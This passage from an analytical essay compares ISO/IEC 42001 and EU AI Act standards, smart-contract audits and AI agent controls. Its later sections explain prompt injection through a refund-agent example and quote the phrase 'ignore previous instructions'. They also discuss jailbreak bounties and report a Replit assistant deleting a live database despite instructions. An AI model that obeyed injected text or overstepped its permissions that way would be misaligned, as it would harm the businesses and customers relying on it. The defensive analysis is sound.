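Amazon's Bedrock service gives customers access to models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock can collect two certificates, one for Anthropic's management system and one for Amazon's. Neither certificate measures how well Claude performs on the bank's documents, and a third certificate, for the bank itself, might not either.

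IBM reported that it obtained certification for Granite, its family of openly available language models, in under three months with no nonconformities. This means the auditors found no unmet requirements in the records and interviews they sampled. A company where nobody was responsible for AI or where staff kept no records would struggle to get this result, so it is some evidence that IBM has an orderly process.

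The strength of that evidence depends on how other companies do. IBM's clean result would be impressive if only one in ten of a certifier's clients passed without a nonconformity, but it would hardly distinguish IBM if nine in ten did. Certifiers do not usually publish such figures. IBM may have been certified quickly because it already had an AI ethics board and long experience with other ISO certificates, which left it little to build, or because the audit was not very demanding. The two facts that IBM reported are consistent with either explanation.

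Neither fact shows how often Granite gives wrong answers, because the standard sets no limit on them. Yet when IBM released Granite 4.0 in October 2025, it described the new models as the first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification. Like CMiC's "certified AI chatbot", this wording applies the certificate to the product, although it covers the process. A company that follows its certified process can release a better or worse model next year and keep the same certificate.

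*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) presents a method for assessing how much a pass under ISO/IEC 42001 can leave unresolved for AI that controls physical machines. The method divides the standard's main clauses into 159 audit questions. For each question, it keeps the auditor's verdict and adds a rating of how mature the practice is, based on whether the practice leaves evidence, whether staff apply it consistently, whether anyone monitors and improves it, and whether it connects to the other parts of the system. It then compares the rating with the level that the risk calls for.

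Surve and colleagues tried this on an invented company that operates a fleet of autonomous vehicles. They found that 89.9% of the audit entries conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of the conforming entries, or about 31% of all entries, reached the method's basic category of high assurance. Under other definitions of the category, the share of conforming entries that reached it ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. The example shows how a company can meet a requirement with a practice that is too weak for the risk, but the figures are not estimates for real certificate holders, because the researchers invented the company and chose the thresholds.

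The researchers also applied the method to a real accident from October 2023, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath it. It had lost track of the pedestrian, its control logic triggered an unsafe response, and remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators also criticised how the company communicated about the accident. A management-system audit could find weaknesses in the company's reporting and in how it prepared its remote staff. Finding the fault in the manoeuvre would have required testing the vehicle, which Surve and colleagues say their method does not replace.

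They point to industrial control systems, where an operator can already use separate standards for its management and its equipment. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, and the IEC 62443 series covers the architecture and components of the control system itself.

### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission has concluded that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not satisfy this requirement. In its view, the standard helps a company set up an AI management system, but "its goals and definitions are not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires.

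The main reason is that the company has to manage risks to different people under the Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The Act protects individuals, and the brief describes "fundamental differences" between managing the two kinds of risk. It also says that the international standards focus mainly on the organisation, whereas standards for the Act need to cover the product as well.

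Suppose the hiring software processes 50,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them. That is 500 suitable people who lose the chance of a job. Most of them will never learn why, so the company might receive two complaints and settle both cheaply. If the company considers only its own objectives, it will see a small risk and may decide that it doesn't need to do anything, even though the risk to applicants is large.

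ISO's management-system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A new market with uncertain profits is a risk under ISO's definition but not under the Act's.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) state the contrast more strongly in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They write that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, while its European replacement manages risk to people outside the provider. They consider these different structures of accountability, which a table matching the two standards' clauses cannot reconcile.

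This seems to me too strong a description of the ISO standard, which requires the company to assess impacts on individuals and society and to consider the results in its risk assessment.

The company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, so it can record the harm to 500 applicants in its impact assessment and still decide it is tolerable. The Act takes part of that decision away from the company. It requires providers to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level, and a public authority can disagree with a provider about what is acceptable.

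### EN 18286 and the duties it covers

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a new quality-management standard for the Act. The two bodies circulated a draft in October 2025 and adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. It announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

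If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. This presumption of conformity comes from the citation, and no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides it.

EN 18286 gave no presumption of conformity until its citation in October 2026, and the presumption does not cover the whole Act. BSI was nevertheless already promoting the standard in July as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard to the quality-management duty in Article 17, which requires a provider to have written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents and the responsibilities of managers and staff.

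The Act's requirements for the AI system itself are in other articles, and CEN and CENELEC are writing other standards for them. Nannini and colleagues match the requirements to the standards as follows ("prEN" marks a draft).

| Duty under the AI Act | Article | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Data quality and bias | 10 | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 |
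| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |

When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, all the standards in the table except EN 18286 were still working drafts, which the committee hoped to finish in the last quarter of the year. The draft on risk management alone had drawn more than 400 requests for reconsideration. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (*Regulation 2026/1744*), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. The regulation cites the late standards as one of the reasons.

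EN 18286 addresses much of the Commission's objection. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft issued for comment, explains quality as "compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" that the Act places on providers. It has explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an annex on consulting the people affected. It also follows the product more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does, with clauses on design, verification, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system need not start again, because another annex matches the clauses of the two standards.

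In the hiring example, the company could no longer treat 500 wrongly rejected applicants as a minor business risk. It would have to assess the harm to them and have a procedure for testing whether its countermeasures work. But an assessor could not learn from a quality-management standard whether a 1% error rate is acceptable. Nannini and colleagues describe the European standards as interdependent, so a provider that relies on them needs the whole set.

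The Joint Research Centre thinks it may be impossible for even the whole set of standards to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expects the standards to specify how a provider should choose a threshold and show that it is appropriate. That is sensible for a law that covers both exam marking and border control, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever checks the provider's reasoning. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider may carry out that check itself.

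EN 18286 also leaves out many of the companies whose ISO/IEC 42001 certificates attract the most attention. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, which reproduces the standard's abstract, says the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems or put them into service. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Claude and Granite, and the Commission's request to the standards bodies did not cover them. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model has a duty under Article 17, but a developer that only supplies the model does not.

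### Does certification change results?

The case for ISO/IEC 42001 is that, to get the certificate, a company has to name people responsible for its AI, assess impacts on outsiders, decide how it will test and monitor its systems, and correct the problems it finds. Many companies would otherwise do some of this late or not at all. Customers, courts and journalists can also ask for the written impact assessment after an accident.

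The standard is too new for long-term studies of whether this leads to better AI systems, so the nearest evidence comes from older management-system standards. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

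Matching makes the two groups more alike but cannot remove every difference. For example, ambitious managers may both seek certificates and run companies that grow. The injury result is also relevant to the Commission's objection. ISO 9001 is about meeting customers' requirements, and adopters did well with customers, but their workers' safety, which the standard does not target, improved much less clearly.

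ISO 14001, the environmental-management standard, is aimed at harm to outsiders and has a more encouraging record. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities that the government regulates as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for each facility's earlier emissions and its record of obeying the law. However, these facilities already had to report their emissions to the government, so managers and outsiders could both see whether the management system was working. Few AI vendors report their systems' errors in a comparable way.

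Certification can also help a company grow without improving its operations. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, followed American manufacturing facilities over 11 years. (The ISO 9000 family includes ISO 9001.) Facilities grew faster after certification, but operational improvements did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where it was harder for buyers to get information about suppliers, which suggests that buyers treated the certificate as a signal of quality. The signal may have been accurate, if better suppliers were more likely to seek certificates, but the certification process had not made them better. Buyers of AI have great difficulty getting information about what they buy, so the certificates will probably help vendors' sales whether or not they improve the products.

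Some companies get the certificate and then largely ignore the management system. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed companies in China that held ISO 9000 certificates. Some used the standard in their daily work, while others did little more than keeping the certificate required. How much a company put into the standard depended partly on whether its customers cared about it, monitored the company and seemed likely to punish lapses. A buyer of the hiring software could apply that pressure by asking for the Statement of Applicability, the latest bias test and the criterion the company used to pass it.

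## Smart-contract audits and what their record shows

Few AI vendors publish their systems' errors, so researchers cannot yet tell whether certified vendors' systems make fewer. The results of smart-contract audits are much better documented. When thieves empty a contract, the transactions appear on a public blockchain, and researchers can compare the thefts with earlier audit reports.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. A lending contract, for example, can accept a deposit, release a loan against it and sell the deposit if its price falls too far. Nobody can reverse a payment that the contract has made.

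### How an audit works

The developers give the auditors a fixed version of the code and agree with them which files are in scope. The auditors then read the code, looking for known kinds of flaw and checking that each function does what the developers intended. Suppose a contract holds customers' deposits and handles withdrawals with these three lines:

```
amount = balance[caller]
send(caller, amount)
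balance[caller] = 0
```

The last two lines are in the wrong order. The caller may itself be a smart contract, and receiving money can trigger its code. That code can make another withdrawal before the third line updates the balance, and can repeat this until the contract is empty. Auditors call this flaw reentrancy. A reviewer who spots it can tell the developers to swap the two lines.

After the manual review, auditors typically turn to automated tools. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) describes static analysis, which scans the code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which runs it in a controlled environment. Auditors also study the economics of the contract. A lending contract that takes a token's price from one small exchange might work as intended and still lose money, because a borrower can push that price up for a few minutes, borrow against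 the inflated deposit and never repay.

Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, collected 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 audit firms. The auditors graded about 17% of them critical or high, and about 60% low or informational. In an audit, the developers fix the findings they choose to fix, the auditors test the new code, and they may repeat this several times before the final report comes out. The process takes weeks and sometimes months.

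A smart-contract audit report records what the developers did about each flaw but includes no standard overall opinion like the one in a SOC 2 report. The auditors work without a licence or a generally accepted standard, and developers can usually skip the audit or keep the report private.

### Fixed fees and bounties

An audit firm usually charges a fixed fee, regardless of how many flaws it finds. In a bug bounty, developers invite anyone to look for flaws and pay only for valid reports, with larger rewards for more serious flaws. Most bounties run continuously on the live system after launch. Developers often use both. Landsman and colleagues found that audit firms carried out more than 91% of pre-launch audits, while bounty hunters carried out 77% of post-launch audits.

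A bounty lets someone who has found a way to empty a contract profit legally from the discovery. In 2022 a researcher reported a critical flaw in Wormhole, a service for moving assets between blockchains, and received $10 million through the bounty platform Immunefi. A reward of a few thousand dollars would have been a poor alternative to theft. Developers can set a sensible reward because they know roughly how much a thief could take.

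Bounties are less reliable at covering a whole system. Small projects may attract few hunters, and those who take part have little reason to report minor faults or weaknesses in the design. Developers also have to sort through duplicate and worthless reports. If nobody claims the reward for a year, the code may be good or skilled people may not have looked at it. A fixed-fee audit at least identifies who reviewed the code and which files they checked.

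Some platforms combine the two methods. Code4rena runs contests, usually lasting three to seven days, in which an average of about 70 reviewers compete for shares of a prize pool. Many more people review the code than the two to four in a typical audit team, but only for a short time.

### Do audited protocols suffer fewer hacks?

Landsman and colleagues studied 4,108 protocols (online financial services built from smart contracts) that launched between January 2020 and January 2025. They matched these to nearly 10,000 reports from audit firms and bounty programmes, and to a database of more than 300 breaches. About 46% of the protocols had hired an auditor before launch. About 4% were hacked within six months of launch, and the average breach cost more than $20 million.

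When Landsman and colleagues first compared audited protocols with unaudited ones, the audited ones had about 36% higher odds of being hacked, even after allowing for features such as size and type of service, though the result was only weakly significant. Audits are unlikely to cause hacks. A protocol that holds a lot of money or depends on outside price data is a better target for thieves, and its developers also have more reason to pay for an audit. The researchers compare this with police stations, which are more common in neighbourhoods with more crime.

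To correct for this, the study paired 1,425 audited protocols with unaudited ones that had looked similar at launch. The difference in the odds of a hack was then no longer statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% lower odds for audited protocols to about 62% higher, so the data are consistent with a modest benefit from audits as well as with none.

Landsman and colleagues also looked for an outside event that led some developers to buy audits for reasons unrelated to the quality of their code. They used the FBI's August 2022 advice that investors check whether a protocol had had an independent code audit. Protocols governed by votes of their token holders responded most, and became about 11 percentage points more likely to hire an auditor. The study found no significant effect of this extra auditing on hacks, but the standard error was about four times as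 large as the estimate, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit.

The results for the leading audit firms are more encouraging. Landsman and colleagues call a firm "top-tier" if it was among the three largest by market share in the previous six months, so the label measures popularity rather than tested skill. Clients of these firms also suffered more hacks in the first comparison, but one statistical correction for selection removed the difference. Using two other methods that, like the FBI test, rely on outside influences on the choice of auditor, they found that top-tier audits reduced the likelihood of a hack.

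One of those methods uses the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues reason that developers who kept a public code repository could now check more of their own code, so they had less need for an expensive auditor. These developers became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier firm. The method works only if ChatGPT affected hacks solely through the choice of auditor, which is doubtful because the same developers were presumably also checking their code better. The researchers also use ChatGPT's release to estimate the effect of bounties, which these developers became more likely to offer. If ChatGPT changed both choices, the researchers cannot attribute the whole change in hacks to either one.

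Landsman and colleagues followed the protocols month by month and found fewer hacks while a bounty was running, but the timing of bounties makes this result hard to interpret. Nearly 80% of hacks happened within six months of launch, so a bounty that starts later covers safer months. Many protocols also start a bounty because they were hacked, and that hack is counted in the period without a bounty. The ChatGPT method gives a reduction of about 28 percentage points in the chance of a hack within six months, which can't be right for a typical protocol because its chance was only about 4% even in the dangerous months after launch.

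As in the studies of ISO 9001, the researchers could not control for differences that nobody recorded, such as how careful the programmers were. An investor who only wants to pick a safe protocol can still learn from the first comparison that an audit is not a good sign of low risk. But a developer deciding whether to buy an audit needs to know how the same protocol would fare with and without one. The study gives that developer some evidence in favour of leading firms and bounties, but leaves open whether an ordinary audit helps.

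Auditors lose some business after a client is hacked, but apparently not for long. Among the six leading firms that Landsman and colleagues examined, a firm's market share was 4.2 percentage points lower three months after a hack at a protocol it had audited, or about a fifth of the average leading firm's share. They found no significant loss after six or twelve months.

Publicity may matter to customers as much as the audit. Three of these firms had audited PolyNetwork, which lost about $600 million to theft in August 2021. CertiK published a technical explanation within 48 hours, and its market share fell from roughly 35% to 25% but then recovered. Hacken mostly reassured its clients in private, and its share fell from between 15% and 20% to below 5%. This is only one case, but it suggests that customers judged the firms partly by how they responded to the theft, which is a poor guide to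 how well they had checked the code.

### What auditors report and where the money goes

Beyer, who works at the audit firm Oak Security, compared the 23,818 audit findings with 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026. The thefts totaled about $7.76 billion, and their causes were quite different from the faults in the audit reports.

| Cause | Share of audit findings | Share of money lost |
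|---|---|---|
| Logic errors | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Access control | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Price manipulation | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Reentrancy | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Stolen private keys | Negligible | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | Negligible | 19.5% |
| Compromised suppliers or dependencies | Negligible | 3.1% |

A private key is the secret code that authorises payments from an account. Together with attacks on voting systems, the last three causes account for 49.6% of the losses but only 32% of the thefts. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit after tricking its staff into approving a harmful transaction. Without Bybit, their share of the losses falls to about 38%, which is still large for causes that code auditors hardly ever report.

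According to CertiK's *Hack3d H1 2026 Report* (2026), flaws in code caused 204 incidents in the first half of 2026 and cost $152 million, while 33 wallet compromises cost $445 million.

Audit findings would differ from the causes of losses even if audits worked perfectly. If auditors found every flaw in the code and developers fixed them all, every finding would be a code flaw and every loss would have another cause. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that auditors look for the wrong things. Beyer warns that the findings and the thefts describe different populations, and does not conclude that audits are ineffective. The comparison does show how much can go wrong where a code auditor doesn't look.

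Beyer also found that 105 of the 218 thefts, or 48%, hit projects that already had at least one public audit. This figure is hard to interpret without the audit rate among projects that suffered no theft. In Landsman's sample, a similar share of all protocols, 46%, had an auditor before launch, but the two samples are not directly comparable because Beyer's includes exchanges and wallets.

CoinGecko's *2026 State of Crypto Security Report* (2026) found that a higher share, roughly 60%, of the platforms attacked since the start of 2025 had been audited. According to dev.ua's *Crypto platforms lost $3.63 billion due to cyberattacks*, which gives the underlying counts, 147 of 245 attacked projects had completed an independent audit, and they accounted for more than 88% of the stolen money. Their large share of the losses is not surprising, because large projects can more easily afford an audit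 and have more to steal.

CoinGecko also checked whether the attackers had exploited flaws in what the auditors examined. According to dev.ua, only about 11% of the attacks on audited projects did so, which would be around 16 attacks. Crowdfund Insider's *Bitcoin and Crypto Security Losses Hit $3.63 Billion as Attacks Outrun Audits* describes the 11% as a share of incidents, which could mean around 27 of the 245, and puts the losses from these flaws at $396 million. On either reading, most attackers got in some other way, such as through an outside supplier, deception or code the developers added after the audit.

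Auditors still miss expensive flaws in code. Cetus, a digital-asset exchange, lost $223 million in May 2025 after three audits. *Web3's Security Crisis In 2026* (2026) traces the theft to a shared mathematics library, in which a check for numbers too large to store failed without warning. More audits do not necessarily solve the problem. Hacken's *Q1 2026 Security Report* (2026) lists six audited protocols that attackers exploited that quarter, including Resolv Labs, which had been audited 18 times.

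### The KelpDAO theft

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH and ran a bridge that moved it between blockchains by locking tokens on one and releasing the same number on another. Before releasing any, KelpDAO's contract waited for an outside service, called a verifier, to confirm that someone had locked the tokens. The bridge used a messaging system from a company called LayerZero. OpenZeppelin, an audit firm, writes that LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two independent verifiers, but that KelpDAO kept the default of one.

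Attackers took over two of the servers that supplied this verifier with data about the other blockchain and flooded the remaining servers with traffic until they stopped working. The two captured servers sent false data to the verifier and correct data to everyone else, including LayerZero's monitoring. On 18 April 2026 the attackers sent a message falsely claiming that someone had locked 116,500 rsETH. The verifier confirmed it, and KelpDAO's contract released tokens worth about $292 million.

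The damage then spread to Aave, a lending protocol, where the attackers deposited about three-quarters of the tokens and borrowed $190 million against them. Aave's contracts also worked as written, but the tokens they accepted as collateral were unbacked.

An auditor could have read every line of KelpDAO's contract and correctly concluded that it releases tokens only when its verifier confirms a message. The weakness was in a setting and in servers that belonged to someone else. If an auditor had been asked to check how many verifiers the bridge used, the check would probably have taken a few minutes. OpenZeppelin has a commercial reason to stress the limits of code audits, because it sells continuous reviews that cover such settings, but its account of what the auditors would have seen is convincing.

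The theft was part of a wider pattern. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) counts about $764 million stolen in 67 incidents that quarter and traces most of it to compromised people, keys and infrastructure.

### What carries over to AI

The problems of scope apply to AI almost unchanged. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to approve refunds, and the agent looks up each parcel in a delivery company's database. An assessor tries 1,000 refund requests and finds that the agent follows the shop's policy every time. Someone who can alter the delivery records can still collect refunds for parcels that arrived safely, because the agent would be correctly applying the policy to false information, as KelpDAO's contract did. The shop also needs someone to examine the database connection and check what happens if the delivery company's data is wrong.

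Human approval has the same weakness. Many companies have a person approve an AI agent's riskier actions. Bybit's staff also approved transactions, but attackers had compromised the outside service that displayed them, so the staff saw one transaction on the screen and signed another. An assessor who confirms only that a person approves each payment has not checked whether that person can see what the agent is about to do.

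The methods for finding and fixing faults carry over much less well. The reentrancy flaw was visible in three lines of code, and swapping two of them removed it. If the refund agent is too generous to customers who write angrily, its developers have no such lines to swap. They have to change its instructions or retrain it, and then test the whole agent again.

Engineers can also replay an attack on a smart contract exactly. The blockchain records every transaction, so they can copy its state from just before the theft and run the same transactions to reproduce it. They can then repair the code and confirm that the same attack fails. A developer who kept the model version, the random settings and the full conversation could often do something similar with a chatbot, but outsiders usually have none of these. Even if the repaired model refuses the original request, it may still accept the same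 request in different words.

The biggest difference is that anyone can see a theft from a smart contract, along with its date, victim and amount. The hiring software that wrongly rejected 500 applicants would leave no such record. An AI agent that pays false invoices causes a financial loss, but that loss appears in one company's private accounts. Repeating Landsman's study for hiring software would require a list of audited and unaudited products and a count of each one's failures, and such counts hardly exist.

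This limits how much anyone can learn about AI audits from experience. Landsman and colleagues had thousands of protocols and public evidence of every major theft, and they still couldn't determine whether an ordinary audit helps. Anyone promising that an AI audit reduces harm is likely to have much less evidence. AI assessors also face less pressure from their own mistakes, since they don't lose market share, even for three months, over a failure that nobody sees.

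### Bounties for model faults

Bounties seem easier to transfer to AI, because people can attack a model without reading its weights. AI companies have already offered rewards for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Whether these rewards have the same benefits as smart-contract bounties depends mainly on the kind of fault.

A bug bounty works best for a rule that the system must never break. If a chatbot must not reveal one customer's data to another, a hunter can create two test accounts, plant a phone number in one, and extract it through the other. The company can then repeat the attack to confirm the report. A continuous bounty also helps because the company may change the model or its instructions at any time, and hunters can test the new version the same day.

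A company that offers bounties for faults in an AI model may have trouble deciding what counts as one fault. When two hunters report the same reentrancy flaw in a smart contract, they point to the same lines of code, so the developers can recognise a duplicate. Two prompts that extract a phone number from a model may look completely different but exploit the same weakness, or look alike but need separate repairs. If the company pays for every wording, it could spend a lot of money without making the model much safer. If it pays only once, hunters have little reason to check whether the repair works.

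Setting the reward is also harder for AI. The developers of a contract that holds $50 million know how much a thief could take. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, there is no such sum to base the reward on, and the people harmed are not the ones who set it, so the company might offer very little for a fault that matters a great deal to patients.

Bounties are least suitable for errors that developers expect to occur at some rate. Even a chatbot with an error rate of 0.3% makes ordinary mistakes every day, and a bounty hunter could collect rewards for them indefinitely. One wrong answer is also very weak evidence of whether the system is good enough.

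A company could instead pay for patterns of failure. A hunter might report that the refund agent often fails when customers have paid partly with a gift card. The company would then write 200 new cases of that kind and pay if the agent got more than, say, 5% of them wrong. This would reward people for finding weaknesses that the company's own tests had missed, and the new cases would roughly show how serious each weakness is. It would cost more to run than a smart-contract bounty, and somebody would still have to decide the right answer in each of the 200 cases.

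## Which control objectives carry over to AI

The shop's refund agent consists mostly of ordinary software. Suppose the shop rents a language model from another company and writes a program around it. The program sends each customer's message to the model along with the shop's refund policy. Depending on the model's output, the program can then look up an order or a delivery record, or pay a refund. The shop already had controls for its website and staff, which an auditor checked every year. Many of these controls still work for the agent, some need different evidence, and a few no longer apply.

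A control differs from its control objective, which is the result the control should achieve. For example, a shop may require a manager's signature on every refund above $200. The objective is that nobody can pay out a large sum alone. Signatures are impractical if an AI agent pays 3,000 refunds a day, but the objective still matters just as much.

Fourteen common objectives fall into three groups for this agent.

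| Control objective | Group | Reason | Evidence an assessor now needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Carries over | Logins and permissions are ordinary software | Who can edit the agent's instructions, and a sample of edits |
| Protection of weights and secrets | Carries over | They are files and keys | The supplier's security report; a search of the instructions for passwords |
| Version records | Carries over | A record can list models as easily as code | Model version, instructions, documents and settings behind a past refund |
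| Supplier terms | Carries over | A contract can cover a model like any other service | Clauses on model changes, incidents and customer data |
| Logging | Carries over | Software can record messages and payments | One refund traced from message to payment |
| Incident response | Carries over | Staff can switch off a tool | A timed drill in which staff withdraw the refund permission |
| Requirements | New evidence | Developers expect some wrong answers | Graded test cases and a tolerated error rate for each requirement |
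| Input validation | New evidence | The model receives instructions and data as one text | Attack tests, and limits on what a successful attack can do |
| Least privilege | New evidence | Anyone who can steer the agent can use its permissions | The worst a customer could do with the agent's tools |
| Regression testing | New evidence | Results vary by chance | Many cases before and after a change, compared statistically |
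| Separation of duties | New evidence | Two models can make the same mistake | The share of the agent's errors that the approver catches |
| Complete specification | Usual means lost | Customers can write anything | Hard limits in code; sampled behaviour for the rest |
| Line-by-line review of the logic | Usual means lost | Nobody can read the weights as rules | Review of the surrounding code; sampled behaviour |
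| Proof that no unintended function exists | Usual means lost | A general model can do much that the shop never asked for | Proof that the program blocks forbidden actions; sampled behaviour |

The ordinary code around the model can still meet all fourteen objectives in the usual way. The groups apply when the assessor also has to check the model or its decisions.

### Objectives that need little change

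The control objectives that carry over, such as access control and logging, apply to the software, files and contracts around the model, so it hardly matters how the model arrives at its answers. An assessor can check who can edit an agent's instructions in the same way they check who can edit a price list.

The supplier can encrypt the weights and restrict who can copy them, as with any valuable file. The shop never holds the weights, so it has to rely on the supplier's security report. It holds the key that lets its program use the model, and probably passwords for its own databases. The shop should keep these out of the agent's instructions, because a customer may get the agent to repeat them.

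Version records for AI need more entries than those for earlier technologies, including the model's settings. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made of questions that most people find easy, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 2.2% of tries at its highest reasoning effort setting and 5.1% at a low one. If the record gives only the model's name, an assessor cannot tell which error rate to expect.

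Supplier terms have to state which company is responsible for each control, because each may assume that the other is handling it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), a free list of controls from a non-profit, comes with separate guidance for five roles. The company that trains the model is the model provider, and the shop is the application provider. If the shop had bought a finished agent, it would be an AI customer and follow different guidance.

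David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests logging the tools a model uses and possibly everything it reads and writes. His article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, is about attackers who hide instructions in text that a model will read. These attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool requests can be an early warning.

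Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, thinks companies can reuse controls they built for ISO 27001 in areas such as incident response. Sigman works for Schellman, which sells audits against both standards and so benefits from presenting them as a natural pair, but the point holds for the shop. Within a minute, staff can withdraw the agent's permission to pay refunds and leave it answering questions, though finding and repairing the fault will take longer.

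### The same aim with new evidence

The shop can still set a requirement such as "refund unopened goods within 30 days of delivery". For a hand-written program, a tester might try only day 30 and day 31. For the agent, the tester needs many cases on each side of the limit, with different wordings and excuses, and the shop has to decide how many errors it will accept. It might accept a 1% error rate on the tone of replies, but almost no cases of showing one customer's address to another.

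Input validation for AI lacks a very good fix that ordinary websites have. On an ordinary website, an attacker may type a database command into a name field, and a carelessly written program will pass it to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the data. An assessor can find these queries in the code.

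A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data. It receives the shop's policy and the customer's message as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. A customer who writes "your supervisor has already approved this refund" may change what the agent does. David C thinks it is quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks. He also warns against filters that look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the attack in endless ways.

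The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more hopeful about predictive AI (models that forecast or score things). Its draft outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), suggests checking incoming data for commands, much as software detects SQL injection. That may be enough for a model that reads a machine's temperature. But one of NIST's two use cases is screening job applicants' CVs, and a CV is David C's example of where an attacker might hide an instruction. His objection applies if the screening model is a language model.

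Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions it needs. NIST extends this to AI agents and suggests that components such as the service running the model have their own unshared accounts. The shop can easily do this, but a list of the agent's permissions is no longer enough evidence, because customers influence how the agent uses those permissions. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. An assessor should therefore ask what would happen if customers could operate the refund function directly.

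He also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. If the rule were applied strictly, the agent could look up the customer's own orders, but it could issue a refund only if the shop were willing to let customers refund themselves within some limit.

Telling an AI agent not to do something does not remove the system permissions that allow it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

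Regression testing checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. In ordinary software, if a test passes before a change and fails after it, the change is usually at fault. But suppose a shop edits the instructions for its AI agent, and the agent goes from handling 98 of 100 cases correctly to handling 96. That difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the shop would need roughly 1,100 cases for each version.

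Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability, several of which would help here. One compares an agent's accuracy on the original requests with its accuracy on rewordings, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Others repeat the tasks with simulated time-outs or with database fields in a different order. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0. A task that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the shop would have to read this score alongside accuracy.

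By these measures, reliability improved much less than accuracy across 15 models over 24 months of releases. The shop therefore shouldn't assume that a new model with a better accuracy score will also be more reliable. The overall score excludes rule violations, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

Separation of duties works when two parties are unlikely to make the same mistake. If an AI agent wrongly approves 1% of refunds and an independent checker misses 1% of those, only one refund in 10,000 goes wrong. If the checker is a second copy of the same model, it may miss nearly all of the agent's mistakes. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes this problem in safety layers that share one model, where a single hostile message or systematic fault can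 defeat every layer.

A model from another company is not necessarily independent either. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from three companies and found that they often failed the same question. In one group of four similar questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. A person may be a better checker, because across 19 kinds of task, people tended to do worst where the models did best (a correlation of −0.64). The questions were not about refunds, so the shop would still have to plant known errors and count how many its own reviewer catches.

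### Specification, review and proof

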